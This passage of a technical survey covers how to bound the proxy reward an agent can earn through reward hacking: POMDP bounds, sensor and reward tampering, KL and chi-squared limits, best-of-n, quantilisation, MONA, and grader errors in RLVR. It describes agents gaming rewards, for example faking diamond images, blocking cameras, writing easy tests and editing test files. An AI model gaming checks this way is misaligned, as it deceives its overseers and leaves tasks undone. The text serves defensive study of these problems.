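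Two further bounds use the fact that the agent never does worse by being told which of several beliefs applies. If a belief is a weighted average of other beliefs, its value is therefore at most the same weighted average of their values. The optimised version solves many linear programs to find the weights that give the lowest bound. The entropy-based version chooses the weights once, favouring the most uncertain beliefs, and reuses them. In the guessing game, the belief after waiting is the same as the starting belief, so both versions can put all the weight on the starting belief, which gives a bound of exactly 0.5.

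### What tighter bounds cost

Krale and colleagues compared these bounds on 14 problems with up to 12,545 states. As in interval iteration, they started each calculation from a looser upper bound, so stopping early still gave a valid upper bound. The table shows five of the problems, with running times in seconds in brackets. The "best policy" column gives the return of the best policy that SARSOP, a leading POMDP solver, found within 20 minutes. The true maximum lies between that return and the lowest upper bound.

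| Problem | States | Best policy | Fast informed | Tighter informed | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 19.4 | 87.2 (<1) | 49.6 (<1) | 40.5 (<1) |
| Grid | 36 | 6.42 | 8.31 (<1) | 8.15 (4) | 7.25 (5) |
| Hallway2 | 92 | 0.34 | 0.98 (5) | 0.89 (52) | 0.88 (777) |
| Tag | 842 | −10.8 | −4.75 (5) | −5.58 (22) | −5.57 (35) |
| Fourth | about 1,100 | 0.06 | 0.09 (102) | 0.09 (432) | 0.09 (>1,200) |

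The tighter informed bound improved on the fast informed bound with moderately more computation, but it was often still far above the best policy's value. The entropy-based bound helped a lot in Tiger and Grid and hardly at all elsewhere. The optimised version did not finish within 20 minutes on six of the 14 problems.

Delaying the agent's information tightens the bound least when the hidden fact never changes. In the code example, the agent learns the code after a step or two, so the fast informed bound is 100γ and the tighter informed bound is 100γ². Krale and colleagues likewise found little improvement in problems where all the uncertainty is about the initial state.

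These bounds can also speed up a solver, such as SARSOP, that refines an upper bound and a policy together. On a small maintenance problem, SARSOP took 616 seconds when it started from the fast informed bound and 106 seconds when it started from the tighter informed bound. On a larger one, the entropy-based bound raised the time from 45 to 945 seconds because the bound itself took so long to compute.

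A tighter bound also depends on more assumptions about what the agent can sense. Suppose that in the guessing game, waiting makes a faint sound that reveals the state, and the designers don't know this. The agent can then earn γ, so the bound of 0.5 and the two delayed bounds are false. The QMDP bound of γ still holds, because it already assumes the agent sees everything after its first action. The fully observed bound holds even if the agent knows the state from the start. When designers are unsure what an agent can find out, the looser bound may be the only one they can justify.

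### Questions that no algorithm can answer

With a step limit, the maximum can be computed, but the computation may take too long. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that deciding whether some policy achieves a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This is the same difficulty as planning with facts and actions.

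Without a step limit, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case:

- **Discounted reward:** no algorithm can always decide whether the maximum exceeds a given threshold, as Hauskrecht reports. But algorithms can approximate the maximum as closely as anyone likes, because rewards far in the future count for almost nothing.
- **Undiscounted reward:** the threshold question is again undecidable, and approximation can fail too. Even for the probability of ever reaching a target, no algorithm can always distinguish a maximum above 2/3 from one below 1/3.

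*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that the undiscounted question is undecidable even for a fixed threshold and an agent that receives the same observation at every step. The proof turns any program for a simple kind of computer into a POMDP in which some policy reaches the target with a probability above the threshold if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that answered the threshold question could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

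Designers can still compute lower and upper bounds on the maximum expected reward when the state is only partly observed. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives a method for the lower bound. It follows the beliefs that the agent can reach from the start, stops at some of them, and assigns each of these the reward that a known policy would earn from there. This gives a finite MDP whose maximum reward never exceeds the true maximum. The method can also use belief clipping, which moves small amounts of probability between states so that a new belief matches one already in the model. The paper's program handled POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, and most of its lower bounds were within 10% of the best upper bounds. To compute an upper bound, a program can stop at the same beliefs and assign each an overestimate, such as the fully observed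 value.

In one example, a hidden change happens with probability 1/2 at each step of waiting, and the agent earns 1 if it acts after the change. Waiting n steps and then acting earns 1 − (1/2)ⁿ on average. This lower bound on the best average reward approaches 1 as n grows, and 1 is also the bound when the state is fully observed. Partial observation doesn't lower the bound here because the agent can wait as long as it likes.

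For the probability of reaching a target, exploring the belief space further always brings the lower bound arbitrarily close to the true maximum. Sound upper bounds also exist for every POMDP, but no method can make them arbitrarily tight in every case. If one could, running it alongside the lower-bound method would approximate the maximum, which is impossible in general. This matters for limiting proxy reward because the limit has to be an upper bound.

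Fijalkow and colleagues describe a class of POMDPs for which both bounds converge. In this class, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so once an agent knows the state, it never loses track of it. The class includes problems where the only hidden fact never changes, such as the four-digit code. For other POMDPs, a step limit or a discount avoids the impossibility result, but the computation is still demanding.

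### When the model leaves something out

Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot don't know that it can tip the bin, so they leave that action out of the model. The calculation then gives a maximum of 3, which matches the intended plan and suggests that the reward has no loophole. But the real robot can earn 5 in its 12 steps.

Checking a certificate does not reveal the mistake. Let W be the number of pieces not yet in the bin. Waiting and picking up leave W unchanged and earn nothing, while dropping a piece in the bin lowers W by 1 and earns 1. Every transition in the model therefore satisfies the undiscounted inequality, and W certifies a bound of 3 for any number of steps. Even a formally verified checker would accept this certificate. But the model omits tipping a full bin, which raises W from 0 to 3 with no reward and violates the inequality, since it would require 0 ≥ 3. Without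 a step limit, the real maximum is infinite even though the certified bound is 3.

Tracking only whether the robot's hand is full gives a looser bound of 6. This bound is the same with or without tipping, so it holds even if the model leaves tipping out. A crude model can sometimes give a valid bound despite what its designers don't know, but they can't count on it. If the robot could make the counter go up without dropping anything, the bound of 6 would be false too.

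### The price of hidden history

An abstract model can be wrong even if it lists every action and outcome, because the probabilities may depend on something it does not track. Baheri and Wei's certificates for tool-using agents assume that a few yes-or-no facts capture everything in the transcript that affects the next state. The agent can read the whole transcript, so it could exploit any dependence that these facts miss.

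Baheri and Wei prove how much a small violation of this assumption costs. Suppose that two histories with the same abstract state can have different next-state probabilities, but that the L1 distance between them is never more than η. The argument has four steps:

1. With the chosen confidence, the estimate from the logs is within β of the average of the next-state distributions at the logged histories.
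2. The distribution at any history is within η of that average, so it is within β + η of the estimate.
3. Designers therefore increase the radius of each confidence set from β to β + η. This lets the worst case move up to η/2 more probability from the safest next states to the riskiest. Since a probability of harm lies between 0 and 1, a single update rises by at most η/2.
4. Later updates only take averages and maxima of these values, so they pass the increase on without enlarging it. Over T steps, the bound rises by at most Tη/2.

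With T = 10 and η = 0.02, the surcharge is 0.1. If the designers accept a risk of at most 0.05, η must be no more than 0.01, even when the original bound is zero.

For accumulated proxy reward the surcharge is larger because, as with errors in a learned model, a shift in probability can affect all the reward still to come. Baheri and Wei do not derive this case, but if each step earns between 0 and 1, the increases over H steps add up to at most

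ηH(H − 1)/4.

This is the allowance for transition errors in the original simulation lemma, with δ = η/2. For η = 0.02 and 100 steps, the allowance is about half of the largest possible return. If the immediate reward also depends on hidden history, by up to ε at each step, the designers must add another Hε to the allowance.

The extra term in the bound covers only small influences, so the list of possible next states must still be complete for every history. If a hidden switch turns an impossible outcome into a certain one, η is 2, the largest possible L1 distance, and the extra term for a probability is T. For example, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A model that tracked only what is on the screen would leave out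 this possibility.

### Why logs can refute a model but not confirm it

If the abstract state captures everything relevant, the next state should not depend on how the agent got there. Baheri and Wei tested this on their logs. For each pair of abstract state and action with enough data, they compared the next-state frequencies after different previous states.

The test found no dependence in any of 160 pairs on the grid or 15 pairs in the file system. When the model left out the fact recording whether the agent has confirmation for a change, the test found a dependence in 4 of 7 pairs, so it correctly rejected the incomplete model.

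Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The test can't examine pairs that the logs barely cover, and comparing previous states doesn't reveal a dependence on anything earlier. Including more of the history leaves less data for each comparison. When Baheri and Wei also included the previous action, the largest measured difference in the incomplete model rose from 0.18 to 0.63, but the number of rejected pairs fell from 4 to 2. On the grid, no pair had enough data left to test.

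Logs can't give an upper bound on η either, because the largest difference they contain may be smaller than the largest difference over all histories. Designers therefore can't measure η from logs and add the corresponding term to the bound. Suppose an exploit needs one particular sequence of ten moves, with five choices for each move. There are about 9.8 million such sequences, so 100,000 random ten-move episodes have only about a 1% chance of containing it. Tests on the logs would almost always miss the exploit, and an agent that later found the sequence could still exceed the bound.

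Designers who add facts to the model after a failed test also need new logs for the certificate, because the original guarantee assumes that they chose the facts without looking at the data.

### Rewards computed from sensor readings

The model can also omit the equipment that measures the reward. A program often computes the reward from a camera image or other sensor reading rather than from the state. If the agent can change the reading, it can earn proxy reward without changing what the designers meant to measure.

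*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) points out that the name for this behaviour depends on how the reward is defined. An agent that fakes the image of a diamond in a vault is exploiting a misspecified reward if the reward is 1 when a diamond appears to be there, but is tampering with the reward's inputs if the reward is 1 when a diamond really is there. A bound on proxy reward has to use the first definition, because the agent is trained on the number the program produces.

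*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* includes the sensor in its model. At each step, the observation is a function of the state and a variable Θ that describes how the sensor relates to the things that matter for the task. Tampering means pushing Θ outside its intended range. In one example, an agent in a grid world earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can visit a tile that attaches a picture of a diamond to part of its camera lens. It earns the most by covering all four parts of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. In a model without Θ, only real diamonds would earn reward.

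Suppose the cleaning robot earns, after each of its 12 steps, the number of pieces that a camera sees in the bin. If the camera is accurate, the robot can earn at most 27, by binning the three pieces as fast as possible and leaving them there. Now suppose it can use one step to put a picture of ten pieces in front of the camera. If the picture stays up, the robot can earn 10 after every step, for a total of 120. If the picture falls down after one step and the robot can use it only once, the maximum is 34. *REALab* (2020) points out more generally that large, lasting changes to the feedback are the most attractive to an agent that optimises it, although they may also be easier to prevent in advance.

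For the bound to hold, the state must therefore include the camera's condition, and the transitions must include every way of changing it. The same applies to the program that computes the reward. In another example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, the agent can change the weights that the program gives to rocks and diamonds. The designers want rocks to count against the agent, but the agent can make both weights positive and collect both. A bound calculated with fixed weights would leave out this possibility.

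Tampering can be less attractive when the reward depends on the same camera the robot uses to find rubbish, because covering the lens also blinds the robot. A separate camera for the reward removes this deterrent. The deterrent is also missing from a fully observed model, where the agent sees the state whatever happens to the camera, so only a bound that accounts for partial observation can reflect it.

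In principle, a reward that depends on the whole history can remove the incentive to tamper. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, designers can reward the agent only while its actions match that policy. But designers who could write such a reward could usually program the policy directly.

If designers can't list every way of changing the reading, they can assume the agent chooses the reading at each step. The bound is then the largest number the program can produce, times the number of steps. For a camera program that can count up to 255 pieces, this gives 3,060 over 12 steps. That is far above the honest maximum of 27, but the bound holds however the robot fools the camera, as long as the robot can't alter the program or the number the program sends.

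## Can restricting the agent limit its proxy reward instead?

The bounds so far cover every policy, so designers need a model of everything the agent could do. Designers without such a model can instead keep the agent close to a base policy π₀ whose behaviour they can observe, such as a language model before any reward training or a simulated human driver. The agent's maximum proxy reward then depends on how much the base policy earns, how often it earns a lot, and how far the agent may move away from it. The unhackability theorems show that even small sets of similar policies are usually hackable, but a restriction can still limit how much proxy reward the agent gets by hacking.

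### Staying close to a base policy

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[ log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ],

where y is a complete answer or episode and π(y) is its probability under the policy π. The divergence is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows as π favours behaviour that π₀ seldom produces. The environment's own transition probabilities appear in both π(y) and π₀(y) and cancel, so only the action probabilities matter.

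A limit on KL gives an upper bound on proxy return in three steps. Write R̂(y) for the proxy return of y.

1. For any t > 0, multiply the base probability of each y by e^(tR̂(y)), and divide by Z = E_π₀[e^(tR̂)] so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Call the result π_t.
2. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(π‖π_t) ≥ 0. Writing this out gives KL(π‖π₀) − tĴ(π) + log Z ≥ 0.
3. Therefore Ĵ(π) ≤ [KL(π‖π₀) + log Z]/t.

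This is useful only if Z is finite for some t, which requires very high returns to be rare enough under the base policy. Suppose the returns are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best choice of t then gives

Ĵ(π) ≤ Ĵ(π₀) + σ√(2·KL(π‖π₀)).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this bound and notes that no training algorithm can exceed it. If the base policy's proxy reward averages 10 with σ = 2, an agent with a KL divergence of at most 2 from that policy can average at most 14.

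Developers often subtract λ times the KL divergence from the proxy reward instead of setting a hard limit on the divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best policy under this penalty obtains exactly λ[KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)] more proxy reward than the base policy. They call the square-root bound unachievable, but a normally distributed reward achieves it, with a gain of σ²/λ and a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²).

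They also rewrite the gain so that designers can estimate it before training, from samples of the base policy's answers. This estimate can miss a rare exploit. Suppose an exploit earns 100, every other answer earns 0, and the base policy produces the exploit once in a million answers. With λ = 5, the best policy uses the exploit 99.8% of the time. But 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of containing it, so the estimated gain is almost always 0.

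A small KL divergence from the base policy does not make a policy safe, either. Wahi observes that an optimiser can move far from the base policy in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or can reach an exploit with only a small move because the base policy already produces it fairly often.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Z is then infinite for every such t, so the bound in step 3 is infinite too.

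Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is not just a weakness of the method. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily low KL divergence from the original. Their construction moves a small probability, about c/x, to rewards above a high level x. This adds at least about c to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as x grows.

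For example, suppose the base policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1, so it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁴ increases its average reward by about 150, at a KL divergence of 0.0031. If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that divergence would allow a gain of at most 0.07. A policy that instead gets rewards above a billion with probability 10⁻⁷ also gains about 150, at a KL divergence roughly 700 times smaller.

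Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. If true utility is light-tailed and the proxy's errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have unlimited proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no more true utility than it. They prove only that such policies exist. They think training is more likely to increase the KL divergence along with the proxy reward, which may also raise true utility.

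The result is better when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with proxy reward. If the proxy is true utility plus an independent error, this factor is the product of one term that depends only on utility and one that depends only on the error. The policy therefore raises true utility as much as optimising utility directly would.

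Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when utility is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normally distributed error with variance 4 inside it. For very high proxy scores, a large error is far more likely than a large utility, so average utility stops rising with the score. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the highest scores favour the top of the range.)

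To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on text written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring inputs found nothing that would help an agent much. Using the best input in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But each sample contained at most 30,000 of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

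Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can distort the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to limit a loss once it exceeded the cap.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to restrict an agent. It leaves the base policy unchanged, draws n answers from it, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this method came close to their theoretical limit on a safety task and a summarisation task, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below that limit.

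The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.62 for n = 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ can be at most ½, so the square-root bound allows a gain of √(3.62/2) ≈ 1.34. No policy can gain more than 1, so the bound is vacuous here, as it already is at n = 20.

Direct counting gives a much better answer. Suppose an exploit has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 0.001, and everything else has a reward of 0. All 100 draws miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, so best-of-100 returns it with probability

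1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

The KL calculation is inaccurate for two reasons. First, the formula for the divergence is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the formula grows without limit but the actual divergence never exceeds log 2. For the exploit, the actual divergence is only 0.34. Second, a limit on KL also allows policies that concentrate on the exploit far more than best-of-n can.

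| Calculation for n = 100 | Limit on the exploit's probability |
|---|---|
| Square-root bound, KL from the formula | above 1 |
| Most that any policy with a KL of 3.62 can reach | 0.62 |
| Square-root bound, actual KL | 0.42 |
| Direct count | 0.095 |

The direct count works because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. An event with probability p under the base policy therefore has probability at most np under best-of-n. Likewise, if rewards are never negative, the expected proxy reward is at most n times the base policy's average, even if the reward has a heavy tail.

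Designers do not need to know p exactly. As with the failed test attempts earlier, if they check 30,000 independent answers and find no exploit, they can be 95% confident that p is at most 0.0001, and so that best-of-100 uses an exploit at most 1% of the time. But they must be able to recognise an exploit. The limit also weakens as n grows. For p = 0.001, the limit rises to 63% at n = 1,000.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n answers at random but favours those with higher proxy rewards. Its bound on true reward has one term that improves as selection gets stronger and another that worsens because of the proxy's error. If the proxy has no such error, it is best to always pick the answer with the highest proxy reward. Otherwise, the best selection strength lies between that and picking uniformly at random.

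### Quantilisation

Taylor proposed a related method, quantilisation, in 2016. The agent ranks the base policy's possible plans by proxy reward and chooses at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each of these plans becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so no event can become more than 1/q times as likely, whatever the proxy reward is. Average harm is therefore also at most 1/q times its level under the base policy, even if nobody can measure it.

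Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy tips the bin in 1% of episodes, each time earning the full 5 points. With q = 0.1, the robot tips the bin in 10% of episodes and earns at most 3 in the rest, so it averages at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2. With q = 0.01, the best 1% of plans are exactly those that tip the bin, so the robot tips it every time and averages 5. Designers therefore have to choose q well above the base probability of a hack.

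The agent also has to quantilise over whole plans. If it quantilises each action separately, the factors by which it can raise each action's probability multiply. With q = 0.1 and 12 steps, a sequence of actions could become 10¹² times as likely, which is no restriction in most settings.

### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can achieve when the rewards it observes may be false. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. For instance, a robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The paper measures regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knows the true rewards.

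Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way and loses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the shower's reward is the only false one or the only genuine one.

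Agents therefore need some assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers know an upper limit k on the number of corrupt states. Even with this limit, an agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 0.99 per step when 100 states might be corrupt and at least two are. An agent that tries to infer the true reward from the observed one can do just as badly, because its observations don't show which states are corrupt.

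Randomness helps. Suppose the agent can stay in any state it likes, and that high rewards are common: at least 10% of states have a reward of 0.9 or more, at least 20% have 0.8 or more, and so on. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √(k/N), where N is the number of states, and stays there. Its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

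If one state in 100 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 and at least about ten states pass it. At most one of these is corrupt, so the agent gets a true reward of at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.9. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.81, so its regret is at most 0.19. If two states in 100 are corrupt, the limit on regret is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the maximiser.

The agent has to choose at random among sources of reward rather than among the actions that lead to them. If one action leads to an uncorrupted state and a thousand lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks a high-scoring action at random will almost always end up in the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that samples policies by the states that supply their reward, but it requires evaluating every policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

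Better data can help more than randomness. If the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the reward in the shower, a majority vote can correct false reports. If at most k states are corrupt, observing each state's reward from more than 2k states is enough to recover every state's true reward.

### A stricter distance

Some policies with a small KL divergence still make an exploit vastly more likely, as the heavy-tailed example shows. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises such changes much more heavily. For two policies with occupancy measures μ and μ₀, scaled so that each adds up to 1, it is

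χ² = E_μ[ μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 ].

With this scaling, the return is an average reward per step. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the base policy's states and actions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀) ≤ σ√χ².

This bound needs only a finite standard deviation, so it covers some heavy-tailed rewards for which KL gives no bound. In the earlier example, σ ≈ 0.87, so a χ² of at most 1 limits the gain to 0.87. The same inequality applies to complete answers. A formula from Mroueh shows that χ² is at most 49.3 for best-of-100, which limits the probability of the exploit to 0.22. This is tighter than the KL limit of 0.62 but still above the direct count.

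Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to bound true reward from below. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation ρ > 0 over the states and actions of the base policy. Measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation there. We can then split the proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1−ρ²), so by the inequality above it can add at most √((1−ρ²)χ²) to the proxy return. Any further gain must come from true reward:

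true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1−ρ²)χ²) ] / ρ.

The square-root term thus limits how much proxy reward the agent can gain without a matching gain in true reward. With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, this limit is 0.44. If the proxy return rises by 0.8, the true return must rise by at least 0.40, but if it rises by only 0.3, the true return could fall by up to 0.15.

To apply the theorem, designers need to know ρ, which requires some data on true reward. As in Liu and colleagues' method, the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that the base policy never shows, because χ² is then infinite. Language models normally give every text some probability, so χ² is finite for them, but it can be very large for text the base model rarely produces.

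Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on these distances in five environments. Three were the traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues used. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing under a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. In the fifth, a language model learns from a small reward model, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

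| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

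Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. A KL penalty on actions prevented this but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Slightly lower insulin doses can be almost the same as the base policy's and still move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Occupancy measures include the glucose level, so a penalty on them reflects the change. In the language-model task, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and χ² did only slightly better than KL.

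These figures are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which a designer without access to the true reward could not choose this way. The χ² occupancy penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions did. But the training program estimates the χ² divergence with a neural network, so a small estimate does not prove that the true divergence is small.

### Optimising one step at a time

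Many hacks need a first step that earns no reward itself, such as tipping the bin so that later drops earn more. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive for such steps by training the agent to maximise only the immediate reward of each action plus an overseer's approval of that action. The overseer may look far ahead when judging an action, but the agent gets no credit for rewards that actually arrive later.

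The cleaning robot then earns nothing for tipping unless the overseer approves of it. Picking up a piece earns nothing immediately either, so the overseer has to approve of that too. If the overseer approves of the right actions, the robot bins three pieces and stops at 3 points.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA avoided this. In a gridworld experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the task. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

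The method lowers performance when a good plan begins with steps whose value the overseer cannot see, since the agent has no reason to take them. It also does not bound total proxy reward. The agent has as much incentive as before to use a hack that yields its reward within a single step, and if it can repeat the hack, it may still earn the maximum at every step.

### How much information does a safe proxy need?

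Designers would not need to restrict the agent if they could specify a proxy that is safe even when the most capable agent maximises it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about the true reward such a proxy must contain. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly.

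Their answer depends on attainability, the highest probability with which any policy can bring about a given outcome. The earlier exploit that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an attainability of 0.096 when the agent has ten attempts. Designers do not know the environment in advance, so the theorem averages attainability over the possible environments. Let p be the highest such average for any outcome, and let v be the average true reward below which designers would call the result catastrophic. Finally, let u be the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective that has nothing to do with the true one, plus half its standard deviation. To reach v, the proxy must contain at least

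(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/u) + (1−v) log₂((1−v)/(1−u)) ]

bits of information about the true reward.

The expression in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. That outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy must also rank alternatives. The factor 1/p appears because about 1/p of them are needed before one is likely to be attainable.

With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent because they assume that specifying one outcome, a record of everything the agent will observe, takes terabytes. The formula gives that much per outcome only if u has trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Nobody has measured u or p for a real system, so we can't use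 the theorem to determine how large the requirement is.

It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about any other's. This is rarely true. For example, two records that differ in one irrelevant character have the same value, and a rule such as "never tip the bin" classifies millions of plans at once.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version that groups the outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the highest attainability of any cell. They then argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If that holds exactly and the environment is deterministic, a cell is no more attainable than any single outcome in it, so the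 factor 1/p stays as large as before.

This answer depends on how far the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the cell's attainability is also one in a million. If their attainabilities are independent, at least one is attainable in 63% of environments, and 1/p falls from a million to 1.6. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. The theorem is strongest where designers have no simple rule that separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones.

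The second main result of Marklund and colleagues limits the agent's optimisation with a KL penalty for moving away from the policies that do best on average without any information about the environment or the true reward. If some of these policies sometimes do better than others, then for any positive information budget, there is a proxy within the budget that beats every uninformed policy when optimised to the right strength. They call this Goldilocks' law, because too much optimisation of the same proxy can be catastrophic. The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find the proxy or the right strength, and the improvement may be very small.

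## What can be bounded when a program grades a language model?

Developers train many language models on tasks that a program, called a grader, can mark. The grader may be a test suite that runs the model's code, an answer checker that compares the model's result with a known solution, or a proof checker that checks each step of the model's proof. It gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the output and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

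When a grader gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to all others, the highest proxy reward on each task is 1. A model can earn this by answering correctly, so a bound on total reward does not measure hacking. The unintended part of the reward is still worth bounding, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) provides the definitions needed. Let R(x, y) be 1 if the grader accepts answer y to task x, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the answer is correct. An accepted error is an answer with R = 1 and c = 0. The useful quantity to bound is the highest probability with which any policy can produce an accepted error.

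For a single task and a deterministic grader, the highest probability with which a policy can get a wrong answer accepted is either 0 or 1, because a policy can give the same accepted wrong answer every time. Over many tasks, the maximum is the share of tasks with at least one accepted error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Rajan that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, accept an incorrect patch. A policy that submits those patches earns an average reward of at least 0.285 per task from wrong code alone. Best-of-n sampling or a KL limit can keep a rare accepted error rare, but the maximum for an unrestricted policy depends only on whether each task has such an error.

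### What can influence the verdict

A model that only writes an answer can earn undeserved reward only through flaws in how the grader judges answers. An agent with tools might also edit the test file, replace a program that the tests call, or find the solution in a forgotten folder. Designers therefore face the reachability question of whether the agent can get to a state where the grader will accept even though the task is not done.

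They can over-approximate the answer without simulating the agent:

1. List everything the grader reads, such as the answer, the test files, software libraries, settings and replies from the network.
2. Add every process that can change something on the list, and everything those processes read.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing.
4. Check whether the agent can change anything on the list other than its answer.

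Like a relaxed planning graph, this procedure ignores the order of events, so it may include routes that could never work. It misses no workable route if the designers know every process and permission. A similar search can start from the tests and the reference solution and follow read access to show whether either can leak to the agent. Applying reachability to graders is an inference from the earlier methods, not a published result.

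In the proof checker Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each logical step. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a false theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may have been written to cheat.

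### Searching a grader for errors

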